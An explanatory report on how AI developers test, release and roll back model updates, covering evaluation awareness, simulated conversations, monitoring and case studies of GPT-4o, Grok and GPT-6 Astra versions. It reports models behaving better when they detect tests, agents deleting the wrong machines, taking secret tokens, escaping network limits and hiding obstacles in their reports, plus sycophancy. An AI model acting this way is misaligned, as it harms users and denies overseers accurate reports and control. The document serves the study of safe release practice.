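A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user. OpenAI has found that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, already affects the results of some alignment tests. Training can increase it. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, signs of it rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late version of one model in the same training run. In a re-alignment cycle, a candidate could follow the new rule during testing because it recognises the test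 suite, then break the rule in ordinary use.

Many tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from purpose-built tests as tests, usually because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

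That experiment measured whether a model can identify a test when asked. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about tests without being asked. References to being tested for alignment appeared in 1.2 per cent of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8 per cent in another, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in 62 and 76 per cent of cases in the two groups, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations. Rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

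A replayed conversation looks real because the user wrote their messages without a test in mind, including the typing errors and changes of subject, and the candidate model adds only the last reply. Replaying works less well for agents, because their tools also have to behave realistically. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work.

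OpenAI pointed out that several models had produced the original work, so the last figure isn't a direct comparison. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this removes only the cases where a model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested.

Apollo Research, an outside group, saw far more evaluation awareness when it tested Astra on purpose-built scenarios. Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. Because of this high awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

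### Simulating a coding agent's tools

An agent may call hundreds of tools in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. To replay the task faithfully, the developer would need every file and service as it was at the time. Connecting the candidate to live systems instead would be risky, because an untested agent could delete data or leak secrets.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model write the tools' responses. They gave this tool simulator four aids:

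- the original conversation, so that the same command could receive the same result, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable collection of responses from the same tools in other conversations;
- access to network services that allowed reading but not writing.

They tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of pairs without the aids and in 49.5 per cent with all four, almost the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this kind of judge, so a different judge might do better. In later tests with GPT-5.6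 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated one in 42 per cent of pairs for Sol and 42.6 per cent for Astra.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated its use by staff and predicted that it would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5 had. Misbehaviour counted as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them.

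The forecast for Astra was better. On 54,218 replayed tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. By the paired test described earlier, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. However, flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common. In one task, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications but instead extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

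OpenAI's monitor relies heavily on a model's written reasoning to find misbehaviour, and the company's tests showed that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal it. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

### WildChat, a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users had free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five newer models.

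Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for three of those models. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50 per cent. That is too weak to decide whether an update is safe. Still, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these old conversations about as often as it had with real users, so replaying old conversations can reveal a new fault that nobody knew of when they took place.

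Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, such as claiming unfinished work was complete, with errors about 37 times as large as for other behaviour. The collection has few such tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse because the grader had little other evidence of the model's uncertainty.

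### Nubank's invented customers

A company can also invent the whole conversation. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank does this for its customer-service agents in Brazil. A language model plays a customer, for instance one whose new card hasn't arrived, and replies to the agent. The simulator also makes up the results of the agent's tool calls, so the agent can attempt a whole task without touching a real account. These conversations can reveal failures that develop over several replies, whereas OpenAI's replays stop after one.

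The simulated customers weren't very lifelike. They typed a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and sent six messages instead of three. In a blind test, Nubank's experts correctly identified 70 per cent of the simulated conversations. When the bank scored four past versions of an agent on both simulated and real conversations, the simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two.

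Nubank used simulation to narrow its choice of model, trying 29 combinations of model and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In simulation, the model it chose failed 35.2 per cent of checks on looking up information, compared with 2.4 per cent for the model it would replace, so the team revised the prompt before testing the model on real customers. In that test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly.

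Versions of the agent developed with simulation took an average of 4.4 days each, compared with 21.2 days for versions of its predecessor. Simulation probably explains only part of this difference, because the later team could build on the earlier agent's prompts and tools. The study also measured service quality more than safety. The simulation never touches the bank's real systems, so an agent can pass these tests and still fail on those systems.

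### What old conversations leave out

Replaying conversations is a poor way to find rare catastrophes. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards, but they haven't tested this method.

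Replayed conversations also leave out new uses. They can't show how people would use a tool the current model doesn't have, and users who know that the model refuses a subject may have stopped raising it. If the new mental-health rule makes the assistant more helpful, people may bring it more serious problems than the old conversations contain.

Users can't react to a regenerated reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates of how often a model misbehaves. To find behaviour that upsets people, OpenAI also uses models to search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened and assess whether ChatGPT caused it. This method needs real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can use it only after release.

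Privacy limits who can use the method and which conversations they can replay. OpenAI's study automatically removed names and other identifying details, and included only users who let the company use their chats to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Its forecasts may therefore be wrong for a hospital or bank that uses the same model through the API, and the hospital or bank could check them only by replaying its own conversations.

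### With only days to test

Building a realistic simulation takes time, but a developer has to do it only once. After that, testing each candidate model takes little new human work, because the conversations and most of the graders already exist. At the 1,000 replies a minute assumed earlier, the developer can regenerate 200,000 replies in under three and a half hours. It can run the old model on the same conversations in about the same time and compare the two sets of replies.

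After a policy change, the graders must apply the new rule to both models, as in the regression suite. The developer will also want extra conversations about the subject of the rule. Suppose the rule is about mental health, and one conversation in 200 concerns it. A random sample of 200,000 then contains only about 1,000 such conversations, far fewer than the 30,000 needed to support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000. Finding 30,000 would mean searching about six million conversations with a fast classifier. The random sample is still useful for finding damage elsewhere, which is harder to plan for.

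The simulation adds human work because someone has to read a sample of the flagged replies and whatever the audit finds. It can't replace the outside testers who look for rare attacks.

Checking the forecasts is harder when updates come quickly. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. For GPT-5.4, the researchers measured the real rates between 7 and 21 days after release. A developer that updated its model every week would have released two more versions before it knew how accurate its first forecast was.

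## Releasing, stopping and withdrawing an update

After testing, the developer has to release the candidate, repair it or drop it. A developer that releases it can start with a few users, watch what happens and put the old model back if something goes wrong. Each of these steps catches different faults, but even together they can't prevent or reverse all damage.

### Release thresholds

A release threshold is a test result, set before testing, that a candidate model has to reach. It can be absolute, such as fewer than 1 violation of the new rule in 10,000 answers, or relative to the old model, like the margin in a non-inferiority test. It protects users only if someone measures the behaviour and a bad result blocks the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's blocking safety tests in early 2025 mostly covered direct harm by malicious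 users. The company also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

A relative threshold depends on how good the old model is and on which tests the developer uses to compare the two. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) rated the model better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In some simulations, it created fake identities to deceive software developers (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Both findings can be true, because the tests were different. But a later model that only had to match Astra on OpenAI's tests could have kept any fault those tests didn't measure.

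Someone also needs the authority to enforce the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and recommends safeguards for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, so the group can't stop a release by itself. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions.

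For Astra and similar models, OpenAI added alignment tests that a model must pass before OpenAI staff may use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate controls for research, staff use and public release. Testing before staff use matters most for agents, because they can do damage as soon as staff start using them. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol ran its clean-up on the wrong virtual machines during internal use.

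### Expert trials and A/B tests

In an expert trial, people who know the policy well talk to the candidate for hours without a fixed script. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". They can reveal faults that nobody has written a test for, such as a change in manner. But a few testers won't see a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers, and a tester's unease is hard to weigh against good test scores.

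A developer can often measure the behaviour behind that unease. If testers feel that the candidate agrees too readily, staff can prepare pairs of prompts that contain the same weak business plan, presented as the user's own in one prompt and as a rival's in the other. They then count how often each version of the model praises the plan only when it is the user's. With one model writing the prompts and another grading the answers, this would probably take a day or two.

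In an A/B test, the developer gives the candidate to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compares them with users of the old model. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be chance must come from the update. OpenAI runs these tests after its safety checks, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. An A/B test lets users react to the new answers, which a replayed conversation does not, so it can reveal answers that annoy people or make them give up.

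Ratings are a poor measure of safety, though. If a user believes their colleagues are plotting against them and the candidate agrees, the user may well give the answer a thumbs-up, which the test counts as a success. Adding more users to the test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The developer can avoid part of this problem by also running its safety graders on both groups' conversations. At the million requests a day assumed earlier, a test group of 1 per cent of users produces about 10,000 answers a day. Detecting a rise in violations from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent takes about 78,000 answers from each version, so the test would need to run for about eight days. A developer that wants to finish the cycle in a week would need a larger test group, which would expose more people to the candidate.

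### Gradual rollout and monitoring

In a gradual rollout, the developer releases the update to a growing share of users and stops if it finds a problem. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and that paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days.

A small calculation shows how much this helps. Let N be the number of requests a day, s the share that the new version answers, and q its failure rate. Monitoring notices a fraction d of the failures, the developer raises the alarm after k of them, and it then needs T days to investigate and withdraw the update. The expected number of failures is

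k/d + N × s × q × T

Suppose there are a million requests a day and the new version fails on one in 10,000. Suppose also that monitoring detects half the failures, the alarm goes off after five detections, and the response takes two days.

| Share of requests | Time until the alarm | Failures before the alarm | Failures during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 days | 10 | 2 | 12 |
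| 10% | 1 day | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 10 | 200 | 210 |

The number of failures before the alarm doesn't depend on the size of the rollout, because the developer has to see five cases whatever the size. A small rollout reduces the harm done while the developer is responding, but it takes longer to reveal the fault. A developer that allowed only two days for the 1 per cent stage would notice about one failure on average, and would almost certainly move on before seeing the five that trigger the alarm.

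The first users to receive an update may also differ from those most at risk. Companies testing an agent might quickly discover that it deletes files, but they would be unlikely to discover that it encourages lonely teenagers to depend on it. If an update changes a rule about mental health or children, the early stages of its release need to include ordinary users of the consumer app.

Monitoring continues after the update has reached everyone. It covers far more conversations than any test, so it can catch failures too rare for tests to find, and it can reveal uses that nobody foresaw. OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour, which requires a lot of computing power. Automated monitoring still needs a grader that recognises the fault, and Astra's written reasoning gives its monitors less information than Sol's did. For a fault with no grader,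 the developer depends on complaints from users, who rarely complain about answers they like.

### What a rollback cannot undo

To roll back an update, the developer loads the previous version onto its servers and moves users back to it. This requires keeping the old weights, system prompt and classifiers in working order. If the service is large, the developer also has to move users gradually enough to keep it stable.

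Rolling back a policy change restores the old rule as well as the old model. If a new law requires assistants to refuse requests for crash diets for children, withdrawing a faulty update would leave the developer breaking that law. The developer should therefore prepare a fallback before the release, such as the old model with the new rule enforced by a system prompt or a classifier, and run the regression suite on the fallback too.

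A rollback also does not undo harm that has already happened. A user may have stopped taking medication on the model's bad advice, and files that an agent deleted may be gone for good. The faulty answers remain in users' chat histories, so when someone returns to an old conversation, the restored model receives those answers as input and may give similar ones. The developer may need to search for the affected conversations and warn the users.

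A developer can't roll back a model once people have downloaded its weights. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its first open model in years to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas (*OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). A developer can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the faulty one can keep using it. The developer also can't monitor conversations on other people's computers. An open model therefore needs stricter thresholds, because the developer can't count on catching a fault later.

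### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

For each such update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately, combines the promising ones and then evaluates the combined model. This time the changes concerned user feedback, memory and more recent data, among other things. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

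Suppose training can reinforce either an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal favours the honest answer, and two new signals slightly favour the flattering one.

| Signals in use | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal and ratings | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Main signal and a second change | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| All three | 1.07 | 1.08 |

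The model gives the honest answer when the developer tries either change alone, but not when both are in place. The developer can find this only by testing the combined model for flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour, staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work had become part of the release process. The existing tests generally gave good results, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

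The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests also measured such ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well on that measure.

Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good scores rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

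The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early use and users' feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in general use for about four days, with the new prompt reducing its effect for roughly the last two. Because the rollout had taken only a day, all users already had the faulty model by the time OpenAI understood the problem.

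OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release. Testers' judgement could be enough to block one even when the A/B results were good. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It had expected the April update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so it promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

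### Grok: a fault outside the model

Grok replies publicly to people on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, apologised and traced the fault to an update to code "upstream" of the bot and separate from the underlying language model, as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

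xAI's own timeline, in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, puts the start of the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The company noticed undesired replies the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours in all, until about 3 p.m., when xAI disabled the bot. People could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

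The update had accidentally restored outdated instructions that led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains. Testing the model with its intended prompt would have missed this fault. To find it, xAI would have had to test the whole system, using the instructions that actually reached the model and a sample of hostile posts. A few hundred posts would probably have been enough, and generating the replies would have taken minutes. There is no public record of xAI running such a test before the update.

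The outdated code may not have been the only cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The two changes came within days of each other, so their timing doesn't show how much each contributed. As with GPT-4o, the changes may have combined to cause behaviour that neither would have caused alone. xAI could have separated their effects by running the same posts through the bot with each set of instructions removed in turn.

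xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system around the bot and said that it would publish the new system prompt. Publication lets outsiders read the intended instructions, but it wouldn't by itself have revealed this fault, which came from instructions that xAI hadn't meant to use. Freezing the public account was also much simpler than OpenAI's rollback, since xAI could stop the replies before it had a working replacement. Copies of the posts had spread by then.

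### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and one of how it reported what it had done during a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

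Persistence is useful when a program fails and the agent tries another way to fix it, but dangerous when the agent lacks a permission and looks for a way round the restriction. Poor reporting makes this worse. If an agent uses someone else's password and reports only that the task is finished, the user won't know to change the password and restrict the agent.

The decision came at an awkward time for OpenAI, which had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) called this pace "breakneck". The company's annual developer conference was the day after the decision, and Jackson noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI had also recently paused training of its most advanced models after its agents entered government websites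 without authorisation. It was probably paying unusually close attention to this kind of fault, so this case may be a poor guide to how it would treat a similar score in a quieter month.

Beaumont called the decision a delay, while other outlets called it a cancellation. OpenAI planned to keep working on the faults and to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The decision applied only to Astra, and on 26 October the company published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra.

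Repairing the base model's behaviour may leave the cause of the problem in place. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause. The developer needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. For an agent's honesty, the developer could keep some kinds of task out of the repair work entirely and test on those at the end.

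Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported the decision, but pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI may have prevented serious damage, or it may have withheld a model that was only slightly worse than the one people were already using.

### GPT-6.2: released with a known regression

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

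GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* discloses this regression and says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce it. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report that the new Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but doesn't say which model it was compared with.

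OpenAI had been testing for this kind of omission for at least several weeks. In early September, the deception tests in its GPT-6 Astra system card covered coding and a broken search tool. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from 7 October, includes a test called "Blocker Deception", as does the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI could therefore measure the fault and decide what to do about it by the time the new models were ready.

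The added instructions help only in Codex. Companies that build their own agents through the API would have to write similar instructions and check that they work. The tendency also remains in the model's weights, so a later change to the Codex prompt could bring the omissions back. OpenAI would need to keep the test in its regression suite and run it when either the prompt or the model changes.

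OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to jailbreak, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, that this only partly solved the problem. The new Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes an unchanged alignment score less reassuring.

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mostly negative early reactions from users. Mowshowitz found the new Astra excellent at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and prone to going beyond the task. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". One commentator's survey of opinion is weak evidence of how often these problems occur, but it suggests that GPT-6.2 had a flaw that wasn't apparent from its good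 scores on professional tasks.

### A test, and someone who can act on it

| | GPT-4o | Grok | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| What changed | Several training changes, including a reward for good ratings | Instructions given to the bot | New version, more persistent at tasks | New versions, cheaper and better at professional work |
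| Relevant test before release | None for sycophancy | None made public | Authorised scope and reporting of actions | Reporting of obstacles |
| Fault found before release? | No, though some testers felt uneasy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time in use | About four days | 16 hours | None | Still in use |
| Response | New prompt, then rollback | Bot disabled, code removed | Release withheld | Released with extra instructions in Codex |

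The two faults that reached users unnoticed weren't especially rare. Users of GPT-4o made the problem obvious within a weekend, and xAI noticed Grok's replies within hours. A few hundred prompts aimed at the right behaviour would probably have revealed both faults, without the 30,000 answers it takes to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Even a good test doesn't help if its result can't change the decision. OpenAI's testers gave a useful warning about GPT-4o, but the release process had no rule for what to do when testers disagreed with the scores. If OpenAI had had a sycophancy test but used it only to track progress, as it did with its deception tests at the time, the update might still have gone out. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had both the relevant tests and a head of safety systems who said publicly that the model had failed to meet the standard.

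GPT-6.2 is harder to judge. Both it and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users what had happened during a task, yet OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2. It may have had good reason to, because GPT-6.1 Astra also did worse at staying within its authorised scope, while GPT-6.2 took fewer improper actions and OpenAI had a partial remedy for the missing reports. But OpenAI published no number for the "bar" that Jain mentioned, so an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed or whether OpenAI applied a different one.

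Jackson argued that OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but shouldn't have been the one to decide, because a company loses money and customers when it stops a release. Barez likewise called for independent oversight. A developer could make such oversight easier by publishing its thresholds and the name of whoever may grant an exception before it tests a candidate. If it released a model that had missed a threshold, it would have to explain why, and outsiders could compare that explanation with the ones it gave for earlier models.

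## Whether faster cycles weaken the checks

About two weeks before the flattering version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT users, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and other groups got to test new models for safety from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter also told the newspaper that the tests were less thorough and had fewer resources than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

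### The dispute over testing time

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a newspaper report that GPT-4 had six months of testing in all, while the reasoning model o3 was getting days. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, a tester says OpenAI should be getting more cautious, and some of its researchers complain that it no longer rigorously tests whether its models could help with biological weapons.

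In *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a short summary of the same report, Borgmann adds that testers often worked on earlier versions of a model instead of the final one. Their results would then have missed anything that the last rounds of training changed. This may matter more than the number of days, because even retraining on the same data can turn right answers into wrong ones.

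The sources were anonymous, and the number of days doesn't show which tests OpenAI dropped. GPT-4's six months may also have included waiting and repairs. The most specific evidence that time matters is in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, where someone familiar with the GPT-4 tests recalls that dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The same article repeats a 2024 report that OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had tested the model. More days of testing would not have helped much if the company had already decided to release it.

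When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. The Decoder reported that developers increasingly update models without retraining them from scratch, and that under the new framework OpenAI planned automated tests that could keep up with these updates, alongside in-depth reviews.

A simple calculation shows how much automation would have to achieve. If testers find a certain fault at a steady rate, after m days on average, the chance that they find it within t days is

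1 − e^(−t/m)

If a fault takes testers 60 days to find on average, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding it within six months but only an 8 per cent chance within five days. Searching ten times as fast raises the five-day chance to 57 per cent, and matching the six-month chance requires searching 36 times as fast. Many faults could plausibly take 60 days to find, although one discovery two months into the GPT-4 tests doesn't establish that as the average.

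Automated attackers could well be 36 times as fast at finding a jailbreak that takes thousands of attempts, since they can run those attempts in parallel. They are less likely to speed up a discovery that depends on a biologist gradually learning what the model knows. Outside testers still had very little time in 2026. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

The newspaper's report was about new models. A developer that changes one rule in a released model already has the old version for comparison, a regression suite and months of real conversations. It can therefore learn more from a few days of testing than it could with a new model, whose capabilities nobody has yet measured.

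### What OpenAI has changed since

By August 2026, OpenAI considered its Preparedness Framework out of date. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company began rewriting the framework and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also ran extra evaluations of its Astra model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the company's first to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and the company put it on the market two days later.

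OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable and are already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them, so the proposal was more a statement of intent than a working control.

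A safety case could help with re-alignment because it ties each claim to its evidence. For the new mental-health rule, a developer might claim that the candidate model still refers questions about medication to a doctor, and support this with the regression results for a particular version. If the developer then retrains the model, it has to decide which evidence still applies. If it reuses the old document, it will miss whatever the retraining changed.

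OpenAI's document of 18 November describes more concrete reviews. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient. These details come from a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

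Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions, replays past coding tasks and checks how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Before public release, the company runs more evaluations and automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also reviews alerts from staff use to see whether the model's behaviour has shifted. Staff use can reveal faults that a few days of testing would miss, but only in the kinds of work OpenAI's employees do.

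Automation can speed up one part of a check more than another, as an incident on 20 September showed. An agent in training exploited a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A new central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people still need time to decide whether to give that order.

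The reviews partly address the 2025 criticism by making particular tests a condition of release. But OpenAI sets the standard and judges whether its own models meet it, and the conditions reported by 日本時事新聞 don't include a minimum testing time. It is also unclear whether a released model has to go through every stage again after retraining on a single new rule. Repeating every stage would make a five-day cycle hard to achieve, but otherwise the most frequent updates would get the least review.

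### The harm done by waiting

Slow testing can also harm people. If a released model encourages some users to stop taking their medication, it keeps doing so while the developer tests the correction.

Suppose that a known fault causes h harmful replies a day. A quick fix takes F days and a slow one takes S. The quick fix has a probability p of adding a new fault, which causes g harmful replies a day and goes unnoticed for u days. The expected numbers of harmful replies are

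quick fix: h × F + p × g × u

slow fix: h × S

In an example with invented figures, a fault causes 100 harmful replies a day. A quick fix takes 5 days and a slow one takes 90, but the quick fix has a 10 per cent chance of adding another fault that goes unnoticed for 10 days.

| Choice | From the known fault | Expected from a new fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fix | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Quick fix, new fault of 1,000 a day | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
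| Quick fix, new fault of 10,000 a day | 500 | 10,000 | 10,500 |

The quick fix is far better if its worst likely side effect is 1,000 harmful replies a day. The two choices are equal at 8,500 a day, and the quick fix is worse at 10,000.

The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the slow fix is perfectly safe. If it has a 2 per cent chance of adding the larger fault, its total rises to 11,000 and the quick fix becomes slightly better again. The slow fix is worthwhile against a fault of that size only if the extra 85 days lower the chance of adding it by more than 8.5 percentage points, and days spent waiting for a meeting don't lower it.

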